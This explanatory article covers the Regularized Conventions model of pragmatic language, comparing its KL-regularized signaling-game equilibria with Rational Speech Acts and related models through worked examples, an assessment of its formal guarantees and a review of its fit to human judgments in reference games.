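# Regularized Conventions, a game-theoretic model of pragmatic language by Jacob, Farina and Andreas

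## Signaling games and the problem of choosing a convention

Regularized Conventions, or ReCo, is a mathematical model from pragmatics, the study of how context lets people convey more than, or something other than, what their words literally say. Athul Paul Jacob, Gabriele Farina and Jacob Andreas, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, posted a first version in November 2023 and published the final one, *Regularized Conventions*, in June 2024 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. They treat speaking and understanding as a game in which both players gain when the listener grasps what the speaker meant, and both incur a penalty for straying from the usual meanings of words.

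### What listeners add to words

If someone says that Avery ate some of the cookies, listeners generally conclude that Avery did not eat all of them. This conclusion does not follow from the literal meaning of the sentence, since the speaker could add "in fact, Avery ate all of them" without contradiction. Linguists call this kind of inferred meaning an implicature.

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic explanation in 1967. A listener considers what else the speaker could have said. "All" is no longer than "some" and carries more information, so a cooperative speaker who knew that Avery had finished the cookies would have used it. Because the speaker chose "some", the listener infers that "all" would have been false. This reasoning contains a loop, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Optimality-Theoretic and Game-Theoretic Approaches to Implicature* points out. The listener's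 interpretation depends on why the speaker chose the word, which depends on how the speaker expects the listener to interpret it.

The same kind of inference works with words that have no fixed order of strength. Bergen, Levy and Goodman (2015), in *Pragmatic Reasoning through Semantic Inference*, give the example of two green objects, a ball and an odd shape that is hard to describe. If a speaker says "the object that I saw is green", listeners will choose the odd shape, because the speaker could have called the other object a ball. Jacob and colleagues describe a similar case with color words, in which a speaker has to pick out one patch of color from a set. People would ordinarily call the patch purple, but another patch in the set fits that word better, so the speaker says "blue" and the listener finds the right patch.

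Two people who talk often can build up such usages over time. A model of pragmatics also has to explain how strangers manage it on the first try, when they share only a knowledge of what the words usually mean.

### The signaling game

The philosopher David Lewis introduced signaling games in his 1969 book *Convention* to explain how signals with no prior meaning can carry information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) recounts his example. A sexton who knows what the British troops are doing places zero, one or two lanterns in a belfry. Paul Revere goes home if he sees none, warns people that the troops are coming by land if he sees one, and warns them that the troops are coming by sea if he sees two. The code works because both men follow it, and another assignment of lanterns to routes would have worked as well.

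In the version that Jacob and colleagues use, one round of the game has three steps:

1. Chance draws a meaning m, with probability p(m). This distribution is the prior.
2. The speaker, who alone knows m, produces an utterance u with probability S(u | m).
3. The listener hears u and guesses a meaning m′ with probability L(m′ | u).

S and L are the players' policies. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. After the guess, the players collect their rewards:

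speaker's reward = 1[m′ = m] − c(u)

listener's reward = 1[m′ = m]

The bracketed term equals 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. The term c(u) is the cost of the utterance to the speaker, who may, for example, prefer short sentences to long ones. If the cost is 0.1, the speaker's reward is 0.9 for a right guess and −0.1 for a wrong one. Each player's expected utility is their average reward over the randomly drawn meanings and both players' possible choices.

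Apart from the cost term, the two players want the same thing, and communication depends on this. Jäger and Ebert (2009) illustrate the point in *Pragmatic Rationalizability*. Robin is cooking a curry for Sally and does not know whether she likes it mild or hot. If he guesses, each of them can expect a payoff of 0.5. If she tells him and he believes her, each gets 1. Another host, Rasmus, dislikes Sally and wants to serve her the curry she will not enjoy. She now has a reason to lie, he has a reason to expect the lie, she has a reason to expect that, and no real communication takes place. Zheng, Li and Beaver (2026) observe in *Strategic Dialogue Assessment*, a study of courtroom cross-examination, that work in this tradition has mostly studied cooperative players.

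### Too many equilibria

The standard way to solve a game is to find a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own policy. In a signaling game, this means the speaker's policy S maximizes the speaker's expected utility given the listener's policy L, and L maximizes the listener's expected utility given S.

In one signaling game, chance draws one of two color patches with equal probability, one bluish and one plainly purple, and the speaker can say "blue" or "purple" without penalty. In the ordinary vocabulary, the speaker calls the bluish patch "blue" and the other "purple", the listener interprets the words accordingly, and both players earn 1 every time. If the speaker instead calls the bluish patch "purple" with probability ε, the listener guesses wrong on those occasions and the expected payoff falls to 1 − ε/2. The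 expected payoff also falls if the listener reinterprets a word. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, so the ordinary vocabulary is an equilibrium.

Now swap the words, so that the speaker calls the bluish patch "purple" and the purple patch "blue", and the listener follows suit. Every step of the argument goes through unchanged. The players earn 1 each time, and any departure by one of them costs both. Only a mismatch hurts:

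| | Listener uses ordinary vocabulary | Listener uses swapped vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| **Speaker uses ordinary vocabulary** | 1 | 0 |
| **Speaker uses swapped vocabulary** | 0 | 1 |

The payoffs depend on whether the guess matches the meaning, not on what the words customarily mean. Jacob and colleagues give an even stranger equilibrium for their color example, in which the speaker calls the intended patch "purple" and its neighbor "green". The number of such vocabularies grows quickly. Three meanings and three words allow six one-to-one codes, and ten of each allow more than three and a half million.

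Some equilibria are also plainly bad. If the speaker says "blue" whatever the patch, and the listener ignores the word and always guesses the same patch, they succeed half the time and neither can do better by changing strategy alone. Bad equilibria can persist even when some utterances take more effort than others. Bergen and colleagues describe one in which the speaker uses the harder utterance for the common meaning and the easier one for the rare meaning. The speaker would use less effort on average if both players switched codes together, but a speaker who switches alone is misunderstood.

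This is a practical problem for two strangers. Jäger and Ebert point out that Sally could reasonably assume one code and Robin the other. He would then serve the wrong curry every time, which is worse than if he had guessed without a message from her.

Game theorists have proposed several ways for players to settle on one equilibrium among many. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people converge on whichever option stands out. When he asked subjects where and when they would meet a friend in New York without conferring, most chose Grand Central Station at noon. Lewis built on this by adding that precedent makes an established convention stand out more and more. The philosopher Brian Skyrms showed that populations playing a signaling game repeatedly can reach a shared code without precedent or an option that stands out, and that which code they reach depends on chance. These accounts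 explain the origin of a language better than they explain a single remark between people who already speak one. In 2012, the linguist Gerhard Jäger doubted that Nash equilibrium was the right concept for one-shot communication, and Jacob and colleagues present ReCo as a response.

### Reasoning upward from literal meaning

Most formal work on pragmatics has avoided the choice among equilibria by having players start from the literal meanings of words, which both know, and reason about each other from there.

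In iterated best response, which Jäger and the linguist Michael Franke developed, each player in turn finds the single best reply to the other's last policy. Franke (2009) set out the model in a doctoral thesis at the University of Amsterdam. Jacob and colleagues write its two update rules, for rounds numbered t, in a form equivalent to this:

L(t+1)(m | u) = 1 if m is the meaning for which S(t)(u | m) is highest, and 0 otherwise

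S(t+1)(u | m) = 1 if u is the utterance for which L(t)(m | u) is highest, and 0 otherwise

In an example from Jäger and Ebert, Robin wants to know which girls came to a party, and Sally knows that some but not all of them did. Both get 10 if Robin responds correctly, 0 if he responds wrongly, and 9 if he chooses a cautious response that suits either case. Saying "some but not all" reduces Sally's payoff by 2, while saying "some" or "all" doesn't reduce it. She first imagines a Robin who takes everything literally. If she spells out the truth, she gets 10 − 2 = 8. If she says "some", a literal Robin can't tell whether all the girls came, so he chooses the cautious response and she gets 9. She therefore says "some". Robin works this out and, since she would have said "all" if all the girls had come, concludes that "some" means "not all". Both now get 10, and further rounds of reasoning don't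 change what either of them does.

The result depends on the payoffs. If the cautious response is worth only 6, Sally does better to use the longer phrase, and "some" drops out of use. Franke's *Free Choice from Iterated Best Response* applies the same method to a harder case. "You may take an apple or a pear" normally gives the hearer permission to take either one, although this does not follow from the standard logic of "or". Franke explains this reading by chains of best responses.

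Players who always choose the single best action are a poor match for experiments in which people give graded answers. The psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman proposed a softer procedure in 2012, the Rational Speech Acts model, or RSA. In RSA, better actions are more likely and worse ones remain possible. Bergen and colleagues give the general form. The literal listener L₀ rules out the meanings that would make the utterance false and keeps the prior odds among the rest. After that, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on:

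Sₙ(u | m) ∝ [Lₙ₋₁(m | u) · exp(−c(u))]^α

Lₙ(m | u) ∝ p(m) · Sₙ(u | m)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". One computes the right-hand side for every option, then divides each result by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. Under the first rule, a speaker favors low-cost utterances that would lead the previous listener to the right meaning. The second is Bayes' rule. For each meaning, a listener multiplies the prior by the probability that a speaker would have chosen this utterance to express it. The exponent α sets how strongly speakers favor better utterances, and as it grows they come closer to always choosing the best one. Jacob and colleagues write the cost as a divisor, but the two versions agree when all utterances have the same cost.

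The cookie example is a game small enough to work out by hand. It has three equally likely meanings (none, some but not all, all) and three words ("none", "some", "all"). Here α = 1 and the costs are zero.

The literal listener who hears "some" knows only that Avery ate at least one cookie, and gives "not all" a probability of 0.50.

The first speaker reasons about that listener. When the speaker means "some but not all", only "some" is true, so the speaker says it with probability 1. When the speaker means "all", "some" would succeed half the time and "all" every time. The speaker chooses between them in proportion to these success rates, saying "some" with probability 1/3 and "all" with probability 2/3. The next listener, on hearing "some", compares the probability that a speaker would say it to mean "some but not all", which is 1, with the probability for "all", which is 1/3. The listener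 therefore assigns "some but not all" a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 0.75.

In the second round, a speaker who means "all" gives "some" a weight of 0.25 and "all" a weight of 1, and so says "some" with probability 0.20. The listener's probability of "not all" rises to 1 / (1 + 0.20), or 0.83. Bergen and colleagues derive the general rule for their two-meaning version of the game, and it also holds here. If p is the probability that a listener takes "some" to mean "all", the next listener's probability is p / (2p + 1). Starting at 1/2, this probability falls to 1/4, 1/6 and 1/8, and approaches zero with further rounds.

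### Starting points and stopping points

ReCo responds to the complaint that a modeler must choose the policy at round zero and the number of rounds before running such a procedure. The table shows how much these choices matter in the cookie game. It gives the probability that a listener takes "some" to mean "not all" under four set-ups, calculated as above. A literal speaker, in the second row, picks at random among the true words.

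| Procedure and starting point | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, α = 1, from a literal listener | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| RSA, α = 1, from a literal speaker | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| RSA, α = 2, from a literal listener | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Iterated best response, from a literal listener | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All four set-ups produce the implicature, and Bergen and colleagues report that its direction stays the same across a wide range of settings. The complaint therefore does little to weaken RSA's explanation of why "some" suggests "not all". It matters more for predicting how strongly people draw the inference, because the prediction ranges from 0.75 to near certainty depending on choices that the theory leaves open.

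The number of rounds may be a fact about people, who may think only one or two steps ahead, but it is hard to infer from the data. Two rounds with α = 1 and one round with α = 2 both give exactly 5/6, so we can't tell from a listener's judgment in this game whether the listener reasons more deeply or chooses more decisively. Judgments from several different games would narrow the possibilities.

The starting point can matter even more. If iterated best response begins with a listener who uses the swapped color vocabulary, the players will keep that vocabulary forever, since each player's best reply is to go along with it. In these models, ordinary meaning influences the choice of convention only by setting the starting point. Jacob and colleagues add that, outside the simplest settings, researchers understand little about where either procedure converges.

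In the 2023 version of the paper, Jacob, Farina and Andreas called such models "highly sensitive to low-level details of initialization and runtime". They attributed this to the models defining behavior as an algorithm for speakers and listeners to carry out rather than an objective for them to pursue. ReCo returns to equilibrium and makes closeness to ordinary meaning part of the players' objective.

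## How the model works and how it differs from Rational Speech Acts

ReCo keeps the signaling game's rewards and subtracts a penalty from each player's payoff. Jacob and colleagues define the two payoffs as follows:

speaker's payoff = U_S(S, L) − λ_S · KL(S ‖ τ_S)

listener's payoff = U_L(S, L) − λ_L · KL(L ‖ τ_L)

U_S and U_L are the expected utilities of the ordinary signaling game. The policies τ_S and τ_L are the default semantics, the players' shared expectations about how people use and understand words before they consider the context. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a policy π lies from its default. In a single situation with possible actions a, it is

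KL(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) · ln[π(a) / τ(a)]

The divergence is zero when a player's policy is identical to the default, and it grows as the player puts more probability on actions that the default makes unlikely. The model adds up the divergences across all meanings for the speaker and all utterances for the listener. This sum is a penalty on the player's payoff, weighted by the regularization strength λ. A pair of policies is a regularized equilibrium when neither player can raise their own penalized payoff by changing policy alone.

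In the cookie game, suppose that a speaker who means "all" would by default say "some" or "all" equally often. Always saying "all" diverges from this default by ln 2, or 0.69, which reduces the speaker's payoff by 0.07 if λ is 0.1 and by 0.69 if λ is 1. The speaker means "all" a third of the time, so better wording for that meaning can add at most 0.33 to the payoff. A speaker with λ = 1 will therefore still sometimes say "some".

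Because of the order of π and τ in the divergence, dropping a usage that the default allows has a limited penalty, while adopting one that the default rules out has an infinite penalty. This suits implicatures such as "not all", in which a word that could cover two meanings comes to cover one. A modeler who wants "blue" to be available for a purplish patch therefore has to give that usage some small default probability.

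Jacob and colleagues intend the default to capture how pragmatic speakers and listeners generally use words, so it need not be literal meaning. For example, a modeler could have the default listener give "not all" a probability of 0.7 on hearing "some", because English speakers usually mean that. But such a default builds in part of the implicature that the model is supposed to explain. RSA has some of the same freedom, since its lexicon can hold values between 0 and 1, as in *Scalable pragmatic communication via self-supervision* (2021). ReCo, however, has separate defaults for the speaker and the listener, and they need not agree. In the cookie game, the default listener gives "not all" a probability of 1/2, although Bayes' rule applied to the default speaker would give 2/3.

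*Incorporating Pragmatic Reasoning Communication into Emergent Language* (2020), a paper at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, combined task success with ordinary usage before ReCo did. Like ReCo, it computed equilibria of a game whose payoffs mixed task success with the probability of each message and interpretation under existing speaker and listener models.

### An algorithm from board games

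ReCo finds a regularized equilibrium using piKL-Hedge, an algorithm that Jacob, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021). They wanted programs that play both well and like people. Programs that learn by playing against themselves are strong but often make moves that people find hard to understand, while programs that imitate people are weaker than the experts they imitate. So the team searched for good moves while penalizing departures from a policy learned from human games.

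For chess and Go, they used an existing method, Monte Carlo tree search. For Diplomacy, a seven-player game in which players move simultaneously, they developed piKL-Hedge. With λ = 0.1, the Diplomacy program predicted human moves about as accurately as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. Jacob, Farina and Andreas all worked on the project. According to its statement of contributions, Farina was the main person who formulated piKL-Hedge, and he handled all the theory.

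The algorithm runs in rounds. In each round, both players compute a new policy in reply to the other's average policy over all earlier rounds, written S̄ and L̄. After t rounds, the speaker's next policy is

S(u | m) ∝ exp{ [p(m)(L̄(m | u) − c(u)) + λ_S ln τ_S(u | m)] / [1/(ηt) + λ_S] }

The first term in the numerator is the gain in expected utility from saying u more often when the meaning is m. The second pulls the speaker toward the default. The denominator controls how decisively the speaker acts, and it shrinks over time, so early policies are more tentative than later ones. It contains a learning rate η, which Jacob and colleagues set to 0.1 in all their ReCo experiments. The listener's rule has the same form, with p(m)S̄(u | m) as the gain and τ_L as the default.

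Here is one update in the cookie game, for a speaker who means "all", with λ = 0.1. After 100 rounds, the average listener takes "some" to mean "not all" with probability 0.65.

1. The gain is 1/3 × 1 = 0.333 for saying "all" and 1/3 × 0.35 = 0.117 for saying "some".
2. Each word has a default probability of 0.5, so the speaker adds 0.1 × ln 0.5 = −0.069 to both, giving 0.264 and 0.047.
3. The denominator is 1/(0.1 × 100) + 0.1 = 0.2. Division gives 1.32 and 0.24.
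4. Exponentiating gives weights of 3.74 and 1.27, so the speaker says "all" with probability 0.75.

This policy then enters the speaker's running average with a weight of 1/101.

If λ = 0, the rule no longer depends on the default and becomes Hedge, a standard algorithm that weights each action exponentially by how well it would have done so far. Players then have no reason to prefer the ordinary color vocabulary to the swapped one. As λ approaches infinity, the exponent approaches ln τ, and both players stay at their defaults whatever the other does.

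### Where the policies settle

As the rounds accumulate, 1/(ηt) approaches zero. If the policies settle down, each player's average policy also comes to match the current one. The update rules then become two equations that the final policies must satisfy together:

S(u | m) ∝ τ_S(u | m) · exp{p(m)[L(m | u) − c(u)] / λ_S}

L(m | u) ∝ τ_L(m | u) · exp{p(m)S(u | m) / λ_L}

The first equation also follows from the speaker's payoff. At the best policy for a given meaning, the speaker can't gain by moving a little probability from one utterance to another. So p(m)[L(m | u) − c(u)] − λ_S ln[S(u | m)/τ_S(u | m)] must be the same for every utterance that the default allows, and solving for S gives the equation. The same argument works for the listener. If the default is uniform, the result is a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose worse actions exponentially less often.

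In the model, speakers stay closer to the default for rarer meanings. This is because the prior p(m) multiplies the gain from communicating a meaning but not the penalty for departing from the default, so the speaker's effective regularization strength is λ_S/p(m). Suppose λ_S is 0.1 and utterances have no cost. For a meaning that comes up half the time, the speaker can shift the default odds between two words by a factor of up to e⁵, or about 148. For a meaning that comes up 1% of the time, the limit is e^0.1, or about 1.1. The same λ_S also has a stronger effect in a game with more meanings, since each is less likely on average.

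The cookie game now reduces to one equation. Let x be the probability that a listener takes "some" to mean "not all", and y the probability that a speaker who means "all" says "all". For this speaker, "all" always succeeds and "some" succeeds with probability 1 − x, a difference of x. The defaults are even, so y = σ(x/(3λ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the logistic function. The listener's equation is x = σ(y/(3λ)) by the same reasoning. If both players have the same λ, x and y must be equal, and

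x = σ(x / (3λ))

This equation has exactly one solution for each λ:

| λ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that "some" means "not all" | 0.545 | 0.598 | 0.788 | 0.961 | 0.999 |

RSA with α = 1 gave probabilities of 0.75, 0.83 and 0.88 after one, two and three rounds. ReCo gives the same values if λ is about 0.23, 0.17 and 0.15, so we can't use a listener's judgment in this game to decide which model is right. Jacob and colleagues report probabilities of 1.00 for this game, which would require a λ of about 0.06 or less if both players have the same λ.

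### Comparison with RSA

RSA uses ordinary meaning only as a starting point, whereas ReCo uses its default policies in every update. Jacob and colleagues note that the two procedures look similar when all meanings are equally likely and utterances have no cost. They suggest reading ReCo as a version of RSA in which players average their past policies and give less weight to actions unlikely by default.

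The paper's comparison with RSA leaves out a difference in what speakers value. RSA's speaker maximizes the logarithm of the probability that the listener will understand, while ReCo's speaker maximizes the probability itself. If a listener never takes "some" to mean "all", using it that way has a utility of minus infinity in RSA, so the speaker never does. A ReCo speaker with λ = 0.1 still does so about 3% of the time, because being misunderstood lowers its utility by only a finite amount. RSA's listener applies Bayes' rule to the speaker's policy, while ReCo's listener adjusts a default toward interpretations that are likely to be right.

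Adding rounds also affects the two models differently. In the cookie game, RSA with α = 1 moves toward certainty, so a modeler who wants a graded answer has to stop it early. ReCo with λ = 0.1 converges to 0.961. Jacob and colleagues run ReCo for 2,000 rounds, which takes milliseconds, and say that further rounds only improve the approximation. The approximation can still be rough after 2,000 rounds. With their learning rate and λ = 0.1, the listener's latest policy gives about 0.95 in this game, and the average policy, which includes the less certain early rounds, gives about 0.9.

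RSA doesn't always move toward certainty, however. With α = 0.5, it settles at exactly 0.75 in the cookie game, and the number of rounds then matters little. A general result lies behind this. Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020), in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, proved that the RSA recursion has an objective of its own. Each step by either player raises, or at least does not lower, the quantity

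H(U | M) + α · E[ln L(m | u) − c(u)]

H(U | M), the entropy of the speaker's choices, measures how random they are once the meaning is fixed. Entropy is highest when the speaker is equally likely to pick any utterance, so rewarding it is equivalent to penalizing divergence from a uniform policy. RSA's speaker therefore also trades success against closeness to a reference policy, with 1/α in the role of λ. This weakens the claim that RSA specifies only a procedure. The remaining difference is that RSA's reference policy contains no information about how people use words.

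Zaslavsky and colleagues also disproved a conjecture that deeper recursion always improves expected utility. Utility can fall because the speaker's step also rewards randomness. They found that α = 1 is a critical value in simple games where every word fits every meaning at least slightly. The best policies form a perfect one-to-one code when α is above 1, and the best policy is to speak at random when α is below 1.

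They then proposed a variant, rate-distortion RSA, based on the theory of data compression. It penalizes the amount of information that utterances carry about meanings. The speaker's rule becomes

S(u | m) ∝ S(u) · exp{α[ln L(m | u) − c(u)]}

where S(u) is how often the speaker used the utterance across all meanings in the previous round. They showed the effect by adding a word such as "friend", which fits every person in the game, to a vocabulary of more specific descriptions. At α = 0.5, the RSA speaker used all the words almost equally often, while the rate-distortion speaker used only "friend".

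| Model | What the speaker maximizes | Reference policy for the speaker's penalty | Listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | Log probability of being understood | Uniform choice among utterances | Bayes' rule |
| Rate-distortion RSA | Log probability of being understood | The speaker's own overall use of each utterance | Bayes' rule |
| ReCo | Probability of being understood | Fixed default τ_S | Penalized for leaving τ_L |

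On data from an earlier reference-game experiment, both versions of RSA generally fit people's answers better over the first few rounds and then worse. The best settings gave correlations of 0.98 for RSA, after one round, and 0.97 for the rate-distortion version, after five. So the number of rounds in RSA is part of the hypothesis about people, a role that λ mostly fills in ReCo. A modeler using ReCo still has to choose λ_S, λ_L and the two defaults.

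Jacob and colleagues also mention a "regularized RSA", in which a base model of language replaces the entropy term. They attribute it to *Continual Adaptation for Efficient Machine Communication* (Hawkins, Kwon and colleagues, 2019) and to later work. Hawkins's team built an image-captioning program that learned a human partner's way of describing pictures over repeated rounds of a game. Its accuracy at picking the right picture out of four rose from 37% to 93%. A KL penalty kept the program's captions for other pictures close to what they had been before the game. Accuracy on unfamiliar sets of pictures fell by 2% with the penalty and by 10% without it.

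This penalty protects a program's general knowledge of language while it adapts to one person, whereas ReCo's helps strangers choose a convention for a single remark. Hawkins and colleagues also put the two distributions in the opposite order, so the penalty is severe when the program stops using a caption it was once likely to use. With that order, the speaker in the cookie game would never completely stop saying "some" for "all". *From partners to populations* (2021), a later paper in the same line of research, replaces the penalty with a Bayesian prior. In its model, people start from what they expect any partner to mean by a word and update as they learn how this partner uses it.

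### What the guarantees cover

Regularized Conventions claims "formal guarantees of communicative success" in its abstract. These guarantees come from the Diplomacy paper and are weaker than the phrase suggests.

A player's regret is the amount by which their total payoff falls short of what the best single fixed policy would have earned. In the Diplomacy paper, Jacob and colleagues proved that under piKL-Hedge, regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds if the learning rate is small enough, so average regret per round approaches zero. When this is true of every player, their joint play converges to the set of coarse correlated equilibria. Barakat (2025) explains this general result in *Learning (Coarse)-Correlated Equilibria in General-Sum Games*. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a shared random process draws a combination of actions for the players, and no player can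 do better on average by committing in advance to one fixed policy. For ReCo, these results apply to the penalized payoffs.

Every Nash equilibrium meets this condition, but so do other patterns of play, as the lecture notes *NETS 412* point out. Suppose that in the game with two color patches, both players use the ordinary vocabulary on even days and the swapped one on odd days. They understand each other every time, and for a small enough λ neither can gain by committing to a fixed policy. But each player's average policy is to choose at random, and two players who followed those averages independently would succeed only half the time. Convergence of joint play therefore doesn't guarantee that players can communicate well using the average policies.

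The Diplomacy paper's stronger theorem covers two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In these games, the average policies approach a Nash equilibrium of the regularized game, which is also an approximate Nash equilibrium of the original game. The players in a signaling game mostly gain or lose together, so the theorem doesn't apply to ReCo.

*Learning in Perturbed Asymmetric Games*, by Hofbauer and Hopkins, gives some reason to expect convergence. It proves that players who make slightly noisy best replies converge to equilibria of the noisy game when they have the same interests. Signaling games effectively meet this condition, because the cost of an utterance depends only on the speaker's choice and doesn't affect the listener's best reply. ReCo's rule is similar to the one they studied but not identical, since its players become more decisive over time.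 Even convergence to a regularized equilibrium would not ensure success, since a game can have several such equilibria and some may be poor.

The remaining guarantee is that, in the long run, a player's average policy diverges from the default τ by at most the maximum reward divided by λ. The ReCo paper describes the divergence as scaling roughly as 1/λ, but the theorem gives only an upper limit, which is very loose in small games. With a maximum reward of 1 and λ = 0.1, the limit is 10. No policy can diverge from a uniform choice among three options by more than ln 3, or about 1.1, so every policy satisfies it. With λ = 1, the limit in the cookie game is 1, while the speaker's actual divergence is about 0.004.

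The limit matters when λ is large or when the default makes some actions very unlikely. If the default is uniform over three options, the limit matters only when λ exceeds 0.91. With λ = 0.1, it prevents a speaker from always using an utterance whose default probability is below about 1 in 22,000, which could matter with a large vocabulary. When utterances have no cost, the equations for the final policies give a tighter limit of p(m)/λ_S on the speaker's divergence for each meaning. With λ_S = 0.1, this limit is 0.1 for a meaning with a probability of 1 in 100.

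## Tests against known implicatures and human judgments

Saying "I got the car to start" suggests that the car gave trouble, while "I started the car" doesn't. Linguists call this a manner implicature, in which a longer or less usual wording suggests an unusual situation. Manner implicatures are a harder test than "some" and "all" because the two wordings are literally true in the same circumstances, so a model can't use literal meaning to match each wording to a situation.

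Jacob and colleagues test ReCo on a small game taken from Bergen and colleagues. The game has a frequent meaning, with a prior of 2/3, and a rare one, with a prior of 1/3. A short utterance reduces the speaker's utility by 0.1 and a long one by 0.2. By default, each utterance is equally likely to express either meaning. ReCo pairs the short utterance with the frequent meaning and the long one with the rare meaning, as in the car example. Bergen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment of their own in which people also settled on the efficient pairing, in one-shot games with three utterances and three meanings.

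Basic RSA can't produce this result at any setting, as Bergen and colleagues proved. The literal listener interprets the two utterances identically, so the first speaker chooses between them only by cost. With α = 1, this speaker uses the short utterance about 1.11 times as often as the long one, whatever the meaning. Because the ratio is the same for both meanings, it cancels out when the next listener applies Bayes' rule. That listener therefore also interprets the utterances identically, giving the frequent meaning a probability of 2/3 after either one. The same reasoning applies to every later round.

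Bergen and colleagues fixed RSA by making the first pragmatic listener unsure of the vocabulary, so that each utterance might have both meanings or only one. Without exact wording, a listener would assume the frequent meaning, so a speaker who intends the rare meaning has more to gain from being exact and is more willing to make the effort of the long utterance. The listener averages over the possible vocabularies and so associates the long utterance with the rare meaning.

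ReCo needs no such addition, because its speakers depart more readily from the default for frequent meanings. Saving 0.1 on an utterance therefore counts twice as much for the frequent meaning as for the rare one. Suppose that λ is 0.1 for both players and that each in turn replies to the other using the equations for the final policies:

1. The listener starts by guessing at random. The speaker says the short utterance 66% of the time for the frequent meaning and 58% for the rare one.
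2. The listener now gives the frequent meaning a probability of 0.92 after the short utterance and 0.70 after the long one.
3. The speaker uses the short utterance 89% of the time for the frequent meaning, and switches to the long one 60% of the time for the rare meaning.

Further replies strengthen the pairing.

### How ReCo selects a convention

The reversed pairing, with the long utterance for the frequent meaning, is also a regularized equilibrium when λ is small. It earns the speaker 0.833 on average, against 0.867 for the right pairing, and both pairings diverge equally from the uniform default. With λ = 0.1, a speaker in the reversed equilibrium still uses the long utterance for the frequent meaning more than 99% of the time.

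The penalty does remove another bad equilibrium that Bergen and colleagues describe, in which the speaker always uses the short utterance. If the speaker never uses the long utterance, a ReCo listener keeps its default interpretation of it, which treats both meanings as equally likely. A speaker who wants to convey the rare meaning then does better by using the long utterance.

Without costs or unequal priors, nothing in the game favors either pairing. Let y measure how closely two players follow one of the two codes, where 1 means always, −1 means that they always follow the opposite code, and 0 means that they choose at random. If both have the same λ, the equations for the final policies reduce to

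y = tanh(y / (4λ))

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. When λ is 0.25 or more, the only solution is y = 0, and the players don't communicate at all. When λ is below 0.25, there are two more solutions of equal size and opposite sign. At λ = 0.1 they are about 0.986 and −0.986, two nearly perfect codes that contradict each other.

A default that favors one code may not rule out the other. If both players' defaults favor the ordinary use of "blue" and "purple" with probability q, then at λ = 0.1 the swapped vocabulary remains an equilibrium until q reaches about 0.86. Below that value, the equilibrium condition alone doesn't explain why speakers keep to ordinary usage.

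The algorithm partly determines which convention the players reach. It starts from uniform policies, so a small difference in costs, priors or defaults can tip it toward one convention early. In a symmetric game it would stay at y = 0. For their tests on human judgments, Jacob and colleagues ran the algorithm with 10 random seeds and kept the run with the highest sum of the two players' penalized payoffs. The published update rule has no random step, so the seeds presumably varied the starting policies. The starting point still matters in games with several equilibria, although ReCo was meant to replace this sensitivity with an objective. Keeping the best run also adds a criterion that isn't part of the equilibrium definition.

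That criterion is efficiency, and Suzuki (2025), in *Communication frictions and equilibrium pragmatics*, shows how much it can explain by itself. In Suzuki's model, a sender describes a person by combining statements such as "Mike is a game theorist" and "Mike is a poet". Both players' payoffs include a penalty that grows with the length of the description, but no penalty for unusual usage. With some probability, the receiver is naive and understands only literal meanings. Suzuki assumes that the players reach an equilibrium with the highest expected payoff and asks what their words mean in that equilibrium.

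If the receiver is never naive, some efficient equilibria contradict literal meaning, because swapping two descriptions of equal length doesn't change the expected payoff. Ordinary usage is guaranteed if the difference in cost between the longest and shortest descriptions is less than the probability that the receiver is naive multiplied by the reward for success. With a reward of 1 and costs of 0.1 for one statement and 0.2 for two, a probability above 10% is enough. Each description then refers to the likeliest situation in which it is literally true, so "Mike is a poet" means that he is a poet and not a game theorist. If the condition fails in this two-statement example, an efficient sender may say "Mike is not a game theorist" when Mike is both a poet and a game theorist.

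Suzuki also considers replacing the naive receiver with a psychological penalty for contradicting literal meaning, similar to ReCo's. That replacement isn't enough, because "Mike is a poet" could then imply that he is also a game theorist. But Suzuki's language doesn't have different wordings with the same literal meaning, so the model can't express the contrast between "starting a car" and "getting it to start".

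### Graded judgments in reference games

Jacob and colleagues test the model quantitatively on four reference games that Michael Frank introduced in 2016. In such games, participants see a few pictures, read a speaker's one-word description, and choose the picture they think the speaker means. The share of participants who choose each picture is a graded judgment, and each combination of word, picture and game is one data point. The table shows the correlation, in percent, between these shares and each model's predictions. "Best response" is a listener who responds optimally to a literal speaker.

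| Task | ReCo | RSA | Rate-distortion RSA | Best response | Literal listener |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | 95.96 | 95.07 | 94.98 | 90.04 | 73.57 |
| Simple | 96.02 | 96.02 | 96.02 | 88.16 | 70.10 |
| Complex | 98.18 | 94.74 | 94.35 | 97.83 | 83.86 |
| Oddman | 94.97 | 94.97 | 94.97 | 94.97 | 94.97 |
| Twins | 97.61 | 97.61 | 98.98 | 93.43 | 97.61 |

Regularized Conventions claims in its text that ReCo improves on the best RSA-type predictions overall and on three of the four tasks. The figures support the overall claim but show an improvement on only one task, Complex. ReCo ties on Simple and Oddman and does worse than rate-distortion RSA on Twins. On Complex, plain best response comes within 0.35 points of ReCo.

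Each model was also scored with the settings that best fit these same judgments. ReCo has two regularization strengths, searched from 0.001 to 10. RSA has α and the number of rounds, and best response has nothing to adjust. Without a test on new judgments, ReCo's 0.89-point lead over RSA could come from greater flexibility. In ReCo's favor, its fit stays high over a wide range of speaker settings.

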